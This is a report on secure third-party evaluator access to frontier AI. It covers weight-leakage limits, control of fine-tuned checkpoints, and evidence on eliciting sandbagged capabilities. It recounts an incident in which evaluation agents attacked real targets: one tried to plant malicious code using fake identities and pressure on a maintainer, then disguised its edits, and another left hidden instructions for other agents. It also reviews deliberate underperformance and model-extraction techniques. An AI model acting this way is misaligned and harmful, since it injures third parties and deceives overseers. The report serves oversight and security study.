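The amount of data that leaves the server depends heavily on the operation. These figures are for a model with 70 billion weights and a width of 8,192, at two bytes per number.

| Result | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for every weight | 70 billion × 2 bytes | 140 GB |
| 10,000 lists of activations | 10,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 164 MB |
| Input gradient for a 100-token question | 100 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 1.6 MB |
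| Finished linear probe | 8,193 × 2 bytes | 16 KB |
| Probe scores for 200 questions | 200 × 2 bytes | 400 bytes |

A 1 GB cap for the whole evaluation would block the full gradient, which the institute doesn't need, and allow everything else. It would also rule out a complete copy of the weights, which take up 140 GB, or 35 GB if stored less precisely, at four bits each. Nobody could reconstruct all of them from 164 MB of activations, because trained weights don't compress nearly that far.

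A cap on returned data doesn't protect small secrets such as the model's width, which anyone can find by counting the numbers in a single 16 KB list of activations. With 100,000 possible tokens, the last layer would take up about 1.6 GB, so a cap of 1 GB per day might protect it for only two days.

An attacker may also need only part of the model. Carlini and colleagues describe earlier work in which attackers recovered a private last layer that a company had added to a published model. If a closed model shares most of its weights with one that an attacker already has, the missing part could be small enough to fit under the cap. Imitating a model can take even less data. The ten gradients in Milli and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits would fit in about 16 KB.

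### Other controls and what they cost

The server could return only aggregates, such as the average probe score for all 200 questions. This would hide most of the detail, but it would also prevent the institute from seeing which answers looked suspicious or checking whether a few faulty questions had distorted the average. Aggregates can also leak individual results. If the average is 0.310 for 200 questions and 0.308 without the last one, the last score must be 200 × 0.310 − 199 × 0.308, or about 0.71. To prevent this, the server would have to refuse requests for groups that overlap too closely. Even then, averaging may not protect the weights. Milli and colleagues found that gradients averaged over many slightly altered versions of an input were about as useful for copying a model as raw gradients.

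Rounding does little harm to some tests. The institute's model gave B a log-probability of −1.61, and rounding this to −1.6 changes the probability only from 0.200 to 0.202. Random noise also does little harm to averages. If the noise in each probe score has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average for 200 questions will typically be off by only 0.007. But the same noise could ruin attribution patching, which depends on small differences between estimates.

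Noise also hides some things better than others. As Khilar added more noise to the toy model's scores, the recovered last layer became steadily less accurate, but the width was still visible at every noise level tested. An attacker can average out noise by repeating a request, unless the server returns the same noise each time. Tlaie and Farrell suggest differential privacy, which adds a calculated amount of noise to limit what results reveal about any one record. This works well for protecting a person in the training data but is less suited to protecting the weights, because they affect every result. Milli and colleagues doubted that it was a viable defence against reconstruction from gradients.

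A query budget barely restricts the institute's work, as long as it leaves room for mistakes. The institute needs perhaps 2,000 queries for its tests and probe. Carlini and colleagues allowed for up to 40 million to find the width of a GPT-3.5 model, because each query revealed only a few scores. If each query returned a full list of scores, slightly more than 8,192 would be enough, so a budget of 20,000 would not protect the width. Developers should therefore limit how many numbers a user receives as well as how many requests they make, and set a much lower limit for gradients.

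An attacker can get around a query budget on a public service by opening many accounts, but this is much harder on a service for a few named institutes. However, if the developer also refuses to release activations, a tight budget stops the evaluator from using extra queries to make up for the missing data, as was partly possible in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection task.

The developer could also check the evaluator's code before running it, or allow only operations from an approved list. Either measure could prevent risky combinations of operations, as OpenAI and Google did in 2024. An approved list is faster to use than a review of every program, but it would keep the institute from trying methods that nobody had anticipated. Reviews could take up much of a 20-day evaluation and would show the developer exactly how the test works. One solution is to approve each program once, using an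 open-weight model, and then let the institute change the questions and settings without another review.

Logging does not interfere with the evaluator's methods, and it can help detect attacks that look harmless one request at a time. For this reason, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often evade such detectors. An institute searching for a hidden behaviour may, like an attacker, send thousands of unusual requests, so the developer should ask about suspicious patterns before cutting off access. Logs also contain the institute's confidential questions, so the two sides need to agree who can read them and when to delete them.

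### How serious the risk is

Researchers at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, held three workshops on the security of evaluator access and consulted 39 experts in all. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the discussions to rate how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of threat. For theft of the model, it rates queries as medium, reading the model's internals as high and modifying them as medium. Modifying internals has the highest overall rating, mainly because someone could use it to remove safeguards or insert hidden behaviour.

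Charnock and colleagues seem less worried. They think evaluators are unlikely to leak proprietary information and that developers can probably manage the risk with restricted interfaces, temporary accounts, user activity logs and legal agreements. But they also say access to activations and gradients carries the most significant security risks.

A "high" rating from Hurel and colleagues means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. The rating doesn't measure how likely anyone is to try the attack, so an attack that depends heavily on activations can still be rare. Charnock and colleagues do make a claim about likelihood, but they give no estimate.

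The high rating for reading internals is also too broad to settle whether a hosted service is safe, because Hurel and colleagues put activations in the same category as weights. The main theft they describe is copying the weights directly, and a service that returns activations but never weights removes that route. A service that returns only probe scores is closer to ordinary querying, which they rated medium. They describe all their ratings as indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, which excluded government evaluators such as AISI from its scope.

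Charnock and colleagues' evidence is also narrower than their warning about gradients suggests. They cite three papers to show that gradient access might let someone recover parts of a model. Milli and colleagues studied image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues used output scores without gradients, and the third paper is the one about a private last layer on a published model. These papers are a reason to test the risk, but not to assume that a few gradients would expose a frontier model.

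The incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe mostly involve simpler failures. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and someone published them online. In 2025, attackers stole login tokens for a chatbot supplier and used them to take its customers' data. Hosted access would have prevented the Llama leak, since the researchers would never have held the files. Someone could still steal an evaluator's login, but they would face the same limits on outputs as the evaluator.

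Tlaie and Farrell reach a similar view by rating threats to remote evaluation on two five-point scales, one for the skill required and one for deliberate intent. Accidentally publishing an access key scores 1 on both. Reverse engineering a model scores 4 for skill and 5 for intent, and a state-sponsored intrusion scores 5 on both. The scores are their own judgements and don't include probabilities, but they suggest that developers should deal with lost credentials, expired accounts and careless storage before worrying much about an institute secretly reconstructing the model from its probe scores.

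Charnock and colleagues' optimism seems justified for the institute's planned tests. Test scores, probe results and log-probabilities for four fixed letters reveal very little, and a small sample of activations adds mainly the model's width. It is harder to judge how much could be learned from large numbers of precise gradients, or from freely chosen edits combined with readings from inside the model. A developer could find out by putting an open-weight model of similar design behind the same interface and paying a skilled team to recover whatever it can. The team would learn the true weights only after it finished, and the developer could then measure exactly how much had leaked and set its limits accordingly.

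## Who controls a fine-tuned checkpoint

Limits on returned data protect the developer's weights, but a training job also leaves a new model on the developer's servers. If the biology institute trains a model to answer questions about hazardous viruses instead of refusing them, the resulting checkpoint may be more dangerous than any version the developer sells. The institute may need the checkpoint for only a few days, but someone has to control access to it for as long as it exists.

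Criminals have tried to make such models. Hurel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a chatbot launched in 2023, whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on confidential data about malware. GPT-J has only 6 billion weights, and a frontier model with similar training would be far more capable. Fine-tuning also lasts longer than a jailbreak, which ends with the session. On a hosted service, the change affects only requests that name the new checkpoint, so ordinary customers would never encounter it. The danger comes from anyone else who can send such requests.

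The risk from a fine-tuned checkpoint also depends on what it was trained to do. A model trained on 300 multiple-choice questions may get better at choosing letters and still refuse to explain how to grow a virus. A model trained to comply with any request is more dangerous, as is one trained by reinforcement learning to break into computer networks. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator's fine-tuning data and notes on getting past safeguards could also help an attacker if they leaked, and that a dishonest evaluator could misuse them.

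### Seven powers over one checkpoint

Control over a checkpoint consists of at least seven powers, which the developer and the evaluator can divide between them:

- storing the files
- sampling (sending it prompts)
- switching safety filters on or off
- connecting the model to tools and networks
- setting how long it stays available
- reading the logs
- ordering its deletion

Commercial services already separate some kinds of control over fine-tuned models. Microsoft's Foundry separates training from deployment. OpenAI's interface has commands to create and delete permissions on a fine-tuned checkpoint, so a customer can manage access to it separately from the training job.

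The services differ on how long a checkpoint lasts. OpenAI lets customers use a fine-tuned model until it deprecates the base model, the version training started from. Microsoft has offered to keep fine-tuned models running after the base model retires. Neither rule suits a dangerous checkpoint from a 20-day evaluation, which could stay available for years after the institute finished with it, or disappear while the two sides were still arguing about the result.

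Proposals for evaluators are stricter. Hurel and colleagues recommend environments that block exports, fine-tuning in an isolated sandbox, login credentials that expire automatically, and contract terms on destroying data. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts and giving evaluators only the access their work requires. Evaluators have also begun to publish their own rules. After an accident in its cybersecurity testing, the UK's AI Security Institute said in its *Incident Report* (2026) that staff must now justify giving a model internet access.

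| Power | Commercial services | Proposals and policies for evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The host keeps the checkpoint | Hurel and colleagues: developer runs an environment that blocks exports |
| Sampling | OpenAI: permissions on individual checkpoints | Charnock and colleagues: temporary accounts with the least access needed |
| Filters | OpenAI blocks models that fail its safety tests | Developers have switched classifiers off for agreed tests |
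| Network | The customer decides what to connect | AISI: staff must justify internet access |
| Duration | OpenAI: until it deprecates the base model; Microsoft: possibly longer | Hurel and colleagues: automatic expiry of credentials |
| Logs | Depends on the service's data terms | Hurel and colleagues: both sides take part in logging and reviewing sessions |
| Deletion | Tinker: user can set an expiry date when saving | Hurel and colleagues: both sides agree terms for destroying data |

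Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to the developer alone, nearly all the procedural and contractual controls to both sides, and no controls to the evaluator alone. This makes sense for a hosted service, because the developer runs the machines. But it leaves the institute relying on the developer's word about whether a checkpoint still exists.

Separating permission to train a model from permission to sample from it can limit the damage from a stolen password. Suppose a thief gets the login of the researcher who starts the institute's training jobs. If that login can also sample, the thief can ask the fine-tuned model about viruses. Requiring a colleague with a different login to approve sampling would keep the thief from learning anything from the checkpoint, though the thief could still waste some computing time.

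The logins and the checkpoint each need their own expiry date. If only the logins expire, the dangerous model stays on the server, and anyone who later gains access can use it. Someone may also be able to use a forgotten account to train another checkpoint after the first has expired. Hurel and colleagues rate forgotten accounts as a high risk, since someone could go on making unauthorised changes long after the evaluation ended. They recommend that both sides look for dormant accounts and use a checklist when an evaluation finishes.

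Control of the logs is harder to divide, because they contain the model's most dangerous answers as well as the institute's questions. A reasonable compromise would let the developer's security staff see who used the checkpoint, when, and how much text it produced. An automatic monitor could scan the text and show people only the passages it flags.

Either the developer or the evaluator should be able to suspend a checkpoint immediately, because a mistaken suspension is reversible. Permanently deleting it before the agreed date should require consent from both, since a developer acting alone could destroy the evidence for a finding it disliked.

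### Screening the data and testing the result

A host can check for danger by screening the data before training or testing the model afterwards. Screening takes few resources and can stop a harmful job before it produces a model. But harmless-looking data can still weaken a model's safeguards, so screening alone is not enough.

Screening also works badly for evaluators. The institute's 300 questions are about hazardous biology, so a working screen would reject them. The developer could have a person review the file instead, but the institute may not want the developer to read its questions. It would be simpler to use the screen to sort jobs, so that a file on school biology could run under ordinary terms and a file on viruses would run only in a restricted environment.

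Testing the trained model measures the hazard more directly, but it can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction q of relevant prompts, the chance that n independent test prompts produce none is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, a test of 100 prompts would miss the problem 37% of the time, and a test of 300 would miss it 5% of the time. A user who can repeat a request hundreds of times will probably get an answer from such a model. These figures assume that the test prompts resemble the ones a misuser would send. A test that asks only about weapons and fraud could miss a change that appears only in conversations about virology.

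A training job may also save several checkpoints. The final one might pass while an earlier one fails, so the host should either test every version it lets anyone sample or delete the ones it hasn't tested.

If an evaluator's checkpoint fails, the developer could place it under stricter controls instead of blocking it, as a commercial service would. These controls could include fewer approved users, no connection to outside networks, and an earlier deletion date. The institute could then measure how dangerous the model had become.

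Access restrictions must be in place by the time training ends. At first, only the host's own tests should be able to sample from the new checkpoint. The developer can then grant others access based on the test results.

### The UK institute's accident in July 2026

AISI's accident concerned how its staff ran the models, and the institute didn't mention any fine-tuning in its report. But the accident shows what can go wrong when an evaluator runs a model with reduced safeguards.

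AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent tries to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. It did 122 runs in total, using seven models. The agents worked inside virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems, but staff had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. The developers' cybersecurity classifiers were off, and the model configurations AISI tested were not commercially available.

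In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

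Another agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore no longer isolated from each other, even though each had its own virtual machine.

AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. It also stressed that no agent had broken out of the sandbox, because the internet connection was intentional. Errors in some task instructions led agents to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not determine how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

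The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July but went undetected until 28 July, when a general security monitor picked up data leaving through the Tor anonymity network. The institute's staff then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. A monitor designed to watch the evaluation itself might have flagged or blocked the agents sooner.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to tighten control of internet access, monitor evaluations while they run, and review how it designs evaluations and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it had made all three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI was able to resume most of its evaluation activity that week, although the security work was continuing.

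Anthropic also acted, pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening containment and monitoring, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

Even if a fine-tuned checkpoint never leaves the developer's servers, it can write commands that a program on the evaluator's computer carries out. The developer can control who samples from the checkpoint without controlling what those commands do. An agreement about a checkpoint should therefore cover the evaluator's computers as well as the developer's, at least when the model can use tools.

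The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) gives similar advice for cybersecurity tests in which a model's safeguards are reduced or turned off. It recommends limited permissions, credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and emergency shutdown rehearsals. It also warns organisations not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. That warning applies even more to a checkpoint whose refusals the evaluator has trained away.

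The institute's multiple-choice test doesn't need the access that caused the trouble. The checkpoint only has to return answer letters, so the two sides could run it without tools or an internet connection. A test of whether a fine-tuned model can attack a network would need tools, and should run on a closed simulated network by default.

### Deleting evidence that others may need

Suppose the institute's training raises the model's score from 30% to 80%, and the institute warns the government that the model has hidden knowledge of dangerous viruses. The developer disputes the result. It also wants to delete the checkpoint, because the evaluation is over and the model is hazardous. If the developer deletes it, nobody can retest that checkpoint on the 200 questions.

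The access a second team needs depends on what it is checking. It needs only the saved answers to check whether the institute marked them correctly, but it needs the checkpoint to check whether the model really gives those answers. To find out whether the training result was a fluke, it should train a new model from the same starting point, which requires the base model, the 300 questions and the settings.

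Repeating the training is the strongest check and doesn't require anyone to keep the dangerous checkpoint. But it works only if the developer preserves the exact base version and maintains a training service that can run the job. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need stable access to the same model after newer versions replace it, so that others can replicate their results. Commercial services don't guarantee this access, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform to new jobs.

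A sensible agreement would keep the checkpoint for a fixed period, such as 90 days, with sampling switched off. Either side could ask to reopen it for a specific check under the original restrictions. The developer would keep the base version and the training recipe for longer, so that if a dispute continued after that period, a second team could train a new checkpoint and delete it after testing.

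If the institute trained only an adapter, storage costs are little reason to delete the checkpoint early. A rank-16 adapter covering 500 matrices, each with 8,192 rows and columns, has about 131 million weights and takes up 262 MB. A large base model takes up far more space, but the developer can keep a single copy for all evaluators.

The agreement should specify what must be deleted on the deletion date. Removing a model's name from the list of available models stops people from using it but may leave its files in place. The agreement should also list earlier checkpoints, backups, uploaded training files and the evaluator's saved answers. Some of those answers may contain the information the developer wanted to keep out of circulation, so the evaluator could keep the scores and delete the text.

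### Exporting an adapter without its base model

The institute might ask to store the adapter on its own systems, so that it holds a copy of the evidence that the developer can't alter or delete. The adapter contains only changes to the model, BA in the formula W′ = W + BA, so it can't be run without the original weights W. To the institute, this looks like a safe way to share control, because neither side could run the dangerous model with only what it held.

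The adapter is harmless only while the base weights stay private. If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, anyone with the adapter can rebuild the dangerous version in minutes. Someone could also use the adapter without the weights if the developer's service accepted uploaded adapters. A 1 GB cap on returned data wouldn't prevent the adapter's export, because it is only 262 MB.

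An adapter also reveals the dimensions of the matrices it modifies, and because it is built from gradients during training, it may carry some information about the weights. The developer has good reason to refuse to export it, particularly since the institute can do little with the file on its own computers.

The institute can protect most of its interest in other ways. The developer could give it a cryptographic hash of the adapter. A hash is a short string that anyone can calculate from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the developer later provided the adapter for a second test, the institute could ask for the hash again and compare the two, but it would still rely on the developer's calculation.

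The developer could also encrypt the stored adapter and let the institute hold the key. A thief who copied the file couldn't use it, and the developer couldn't run it again without asking the institute. However, the server has to decrypt the adapter to run it, and a dishonest developer could make a copy then. The key would still prevent casual reuse and give the institute a simple way to withdraw its consent.

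The British government anticipated some of these technical needs. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its early overview of the body that later became AISI, lists secure methods for fine-tuning systems among the tools the institute might provide.

### Using an old adapter on a new model

Developers may change a model during an evaluation. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly in the 20 business days before its release. If the institute receives a new version on day 15, it may want to attach the adapter it has already trained and rerun the 200 questions, which would take much less time than another training job.

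The server can apply an old adapter to an updated model only if the matrices have the same dimensions in both versions. Even then, the adapter may not work properly, because it was trained to correct the old weights. Suppose one weight was 0.2 in the old version and the adapter added 0.6, for a total of 0.8. If the developer's update raised that weight to 0.7, the total would be 1.3. Across millions of weights, such differences may cancel out, or they may ruin the model's answers.

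A higher score with the old adapter is therefore stronger evidence than an unchanged one. If the new version scores 30% alone and 80% with the old adapter, it almost certainly still has the knowledge that the institute found in the old version. If the score stays at 30%, the developer may have removed the knowledge, or the adapter may not work with the new weights. The institute would have to train again on the same 300 questions to find out which.

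The institute also can't assume that a new version behaves like the old one in other ways. Ticong reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 80% of simulation runs with Mythos 5 but about 30% with Mythos 5.1. An adapter that removes refusals could have a stronger or weaker effect on the new version, and finding out which would require testing the combination.

For this reason, permission to use an adapter should cover only one base version. If the institute asks to attach the adapter to another version, the host should treat the combination as a new checkpoint, test it before anyone else can sample from it, and set a new deletion date. The host could automate the tests and finish them much faster than a training job, so the institute would still save most of the time it hoped to.

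## Whether fine-tuning reveals capabilities that prompting misses

Hosted training costs the developer staff time and leaves it with dangerous checkpoints to guard, so evaluators need a good reason to ask for it. Their main argument is that a dangerous model can look safe to someone who only sends it prompts. The argument has four premises:

1. A model can have an ability that prompting doesn't reveal.
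2. Fine-tuning brings the ability out.
3. A higher score after training shows that the model already had the ability, and not that the training taught it.
4. A training job on the developer's servers can be as strong as the training a real attacker would do.

Experiments show fairly clearly that prompting can miss abilities that fine-tuning recovers, although most of this evidence comes from models that researchers built to underperform. It is much harder to tell whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. Whether a hosted fine-tuning job matches what a real attacker could do depends on who the attacker is.

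### Abilities that prompting misses

Hidden abilities are hard to study because researchers seldom know the full abilities of an ordinary model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained language models, most with about 7 billion weights, to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They could then use the password to measure how much ability was hidden from anyone who didn't know it.

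By one definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French-English dictionary. The ability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know a prompt that works.

A password-locked model proves only that hidden abilities are possible. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied a situation closer to what developers do, in which someone tries to remove dangerous knowledge and doesn't fully succeed. They used eight "unlearning" methods to make Llama 3 8B forget hazardous biology, which gave them 65 versions of the model. They then tried to get the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six kinds of tampering, which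 means changing the model's weights or activations. These are the scores on four-option biology questions for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods:

| Version of the model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
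| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting left most of the knowledge in the model, but an evaluator who could only send prompts would have concluded that it had worked, since even the best prompt-based attack barely beat guessing. Tamper attack resistance held up better, but it also impaired the model's ability to write fluently.

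The UK's AI Security Institute tested prompting under more realistic conditions in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. The red team had trained two of them from Llama 3.3 70B to sandbag by imitating the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. One, Cedar, underperformed on many subjects unless given a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on cybersecurity challenges that required tools. The remaining three did not sandbag, though two had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

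The blue team first spent 160 person-hours investigating the models without being able to train them. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and used probes for deception, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and announced that only Cedar, which was in fact sandbagging, was fit to release. Cedar had improved less with the team's prompts than one of the innocent models had, so a large gain from a better prompt was a poor sign of sandbagging.

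Models are known to have underperformed in only a few cases where nobody set out to make them do so. Greenblatt and colleagues mention earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2025) describes a setting in which Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, underperformed although nobody had told it to. Adding random noise to its weights restored its full performance, so the model must already have had the ability.

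### How well fine-tuning brings them out

Greenblatt and colleagues tried to unlock their models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 examples was hardly better than training on four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. The biology institute's set of 300 questions is therefore about the right size.

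Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. Training on a subject that the model had never hidden helped much less. Transfer between subjects was also unreliable in the auditing game. Cedar improved at cybersecurity after training on a science question, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve the cybersecurity skills it was hiding. A developer who wants to avoid handling hazardous data therefore can't simply ask the institute to train on school biology instead.

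Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where the evaluator can recognise a good answer but can't write one. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model so rarely solved a problem that there was little to reward.

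These were small models by current standards, and the researchers had added the lock late, by fine-tuning. When they instead locked some tiny models from the start of training, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. The locked 7B models had also had special training in the hidden tasks, which may have made the ability easier to recover than it would be in an ordinary model.

Hofstätter and colleagues made the test harder in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by using both password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, which had extra training to divert their activations whenever they were locked. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Nudging the activations in a fixed direction failed,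 and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning is still the most widely adopted approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026).

Le and colleagues found that changing activations can work after all, if the change is the right size. Their edit adds one term to the formula for removing test awareness:

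h′ = h − (h · v) v + t v

Here v is the direction that separates honest answers from deliberately poor ones, and t is the value along v when the model answers honestly. In a small Qwen model, the value along v was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. The ability stayed hidden until the edit had moved the value about 60% of the way from −28 to +68. Setting the value to zero, less than a third of the way, recovered only 26% of the missing performance, while setting it to t recovered nearly all of it.

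This edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions across eleven password-locked models with up to 32 billion weights, about as much as fine-tuning did. It also worked on a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to fail whenever a prompt suggested a test. A hosted service could offer such edits without creating a dangerous checkpoint.

The method's weakness is that it needs a few examples of the model answering honestly. Le and colleagues could produce them because they knew the password or the cue. The institute doesn't know whether its model has hidden capabilities, let alone what would reveal them. It could find a direction by instructing a model to fail, but Le and colleagues found that such a direction doesn't work on a model trained to fail. The edits also didn't restore the circuit-broken models. Fine-tuning requires less from the evaluator, who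 needs only correct answers.

In the second half of the auditing game, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned four of the five, each time on a single correct answer that a Claude model had written to a test question, and checked how far the score rose. Cedar improved so much that the team correctly changed its verdict. The team also cleared one innocent model but now got Oak wrong, so it still judged only two of the five correctly. It had run out of time to train Oak on a cybersecurity task. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed it.

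The largest of these experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, trained it to give plausible but wrong answers to hard questions in mathematics, science and programming. They then tried to recover its real ability with help from weaker models only, since evaluators may one day test models that know more than they do. The figures come from The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*:

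| Training method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating answers from GPT-4o-mini | 85% to 94% |
| Imitating answers from Llama 3.1 8B | As low as 40%, on mathematics |
| Imitating ten answers known to be correct | 83% to 99% |
| Imitating a weaker model, then reinforcement learning | 88% to 99% |

Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, usually because the model learned to write answers that fooled the weaker model grading them. Training also recovered much less performance when the model could distinguish training from ordinary use, so a low score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability.

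Some of these successes may be less impressive than they look. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* found that training recovered a model's performance mostly by making it worse at following its system prompt, which contained the instruction to sandbag. The training did not teach the model an aversion to sandbagging. Something similar could have happened in Ryd and colleagues' experiment, which also triggered sandbagging through a system prompt. A model that underperformed for reasons of its own would have no such instruction, so making it worse at following its system prompt might not restore its performance.

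| Study | Models | Why they underperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Mostly 7 billion weights | Built to hide abilities behind a password |
| *The Elicitation Game* | Includes Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B | Built to hide abilities, some with circuit-breaking added |
| Che and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Trained to forget hazardous biology |
| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Llama 3.3 70B | Built to hide abilities by imitating a weaker model |
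| Ryd and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Built to sandbag when the system prompt says so |
| Le and colleagues | Eleven models, 1.5 to 32 billion weights | Built to hide abilities behind a password |
| *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* | Mistral Large | Unknown; nobody told it to in the setting described above |

Only the last case involves a model that nobody had instructed or altered to underperform, and there the researchers used noise instead of fine-tuning. Noise isn't a reliable substitute, since it failed on all eleven of Le and colleagues' password-locked models. The evidence for fine-tuning therefore comes almost entirely from artificial cases. A model that learned to hide an ability on its own might use a more complicated method than checking for a password.

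### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Oak's result after the game shows why a big improvement is hard to interpret. Training on one example raised its cybersecurity score by about 35 points, but giving it the password raised the score by only 13. So more than half of the gain came from something other than what the red team had hidden, probably because the example also helped Oak with the format of the task or with using its tools. Innocent models improved too. One gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the blue team's trusted comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks.

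The blue team also inflated these gains by training for many epochs and reporting whichever epoch had the best test score. An evaluator can avoid this by using separate validation questions to choose the epoch.

The obvious remedy is to give the same training to a reference model that is known to hide nothing. Suppose the institute writes 200 short-answer questions, so that guessing earns almost nothing, and gets these invented results:

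| Model | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Reference | 20% | 58% | 38 points |

The suspect model's score rose sharply after fine-tuning, but so did the score of a reference model that wasn't hiding any capabilities. The suspect model gained only 2 points more, or four questions out of 200, which could easily be chance. The institute therefore has almost no evidence that the suspect model was hiding anything. But it can't rule that out, because the reference model may have learned the material from the training examples while the suspect model stopped concealing capabilities it already had. Both would then end up with about the same score.

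The 60% score matters most for worst-case risk, because anyone who can run the same training will get a model that answers 60% of the questions, whether the knowledge was already hidden in the model or was added by the training. The reference model is nearly as worrying, at 58%. If its weights are already public, attackers can train it today and would gain very little on this task by stealing the suspect model.

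If the reference had risen only to 25%, the institute would have much better evidence of hiding, but it would still need to rule out that the suspect just learned faster. The auditing game had this problem, because the trusted model had 8 billion weights and both sandbagging models had 70 billion. A good reference should have about the same general capability as the suspect, and the institute needs some independent reason to trust it. Few models will meet both conditions when the suspect is the most capable model in the world.

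Another approach is to measure how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can start from exactly the same score. The institute could look for the difference in the learning curve, as described earlier. To put a number on it, Donoway and colleagues propose a measure called excess description length:

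EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new questions. The sum is the amount of useful information, in bits, that the model took from the training data.

A model that is guessing on the institute's original four-option questions has a loss of 2 bits per question. Suppose that training brings two such models down to 0.5 bits, so that they finish with the same score. If the first model already knew the biology, its loss might drop to 0.5 after the first ten questions, and its total excess over the final loss would be 10 × 1.5, or 15 bits. If the second had to learn the biology, its loss might fall steadily over all 300 questions, with an average excess of 0.75 bits and a total of 225 bits.

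*Bits That Count* (2026) reports this pattern in real language models of several families and sizes, on tasks including arithmetic and science questions. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and in many cases it took only a few bits from a single example. The institute could calculate this measure on any hosted service that returns the loss at each step, as Tinker does.

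Donoway and colleagues show that learning the answer format also makes the loss drop quickly at the start of training, so an early drop doesn't always mean that the model already had knowledge of the subject. The control described earlier, a second copy trained on questions in the same format about an unrelated subject, would help to distinguish these two causes. The institute would also need to calibrate the measure on open-weight models, including some that it knew had not been trained on virology.

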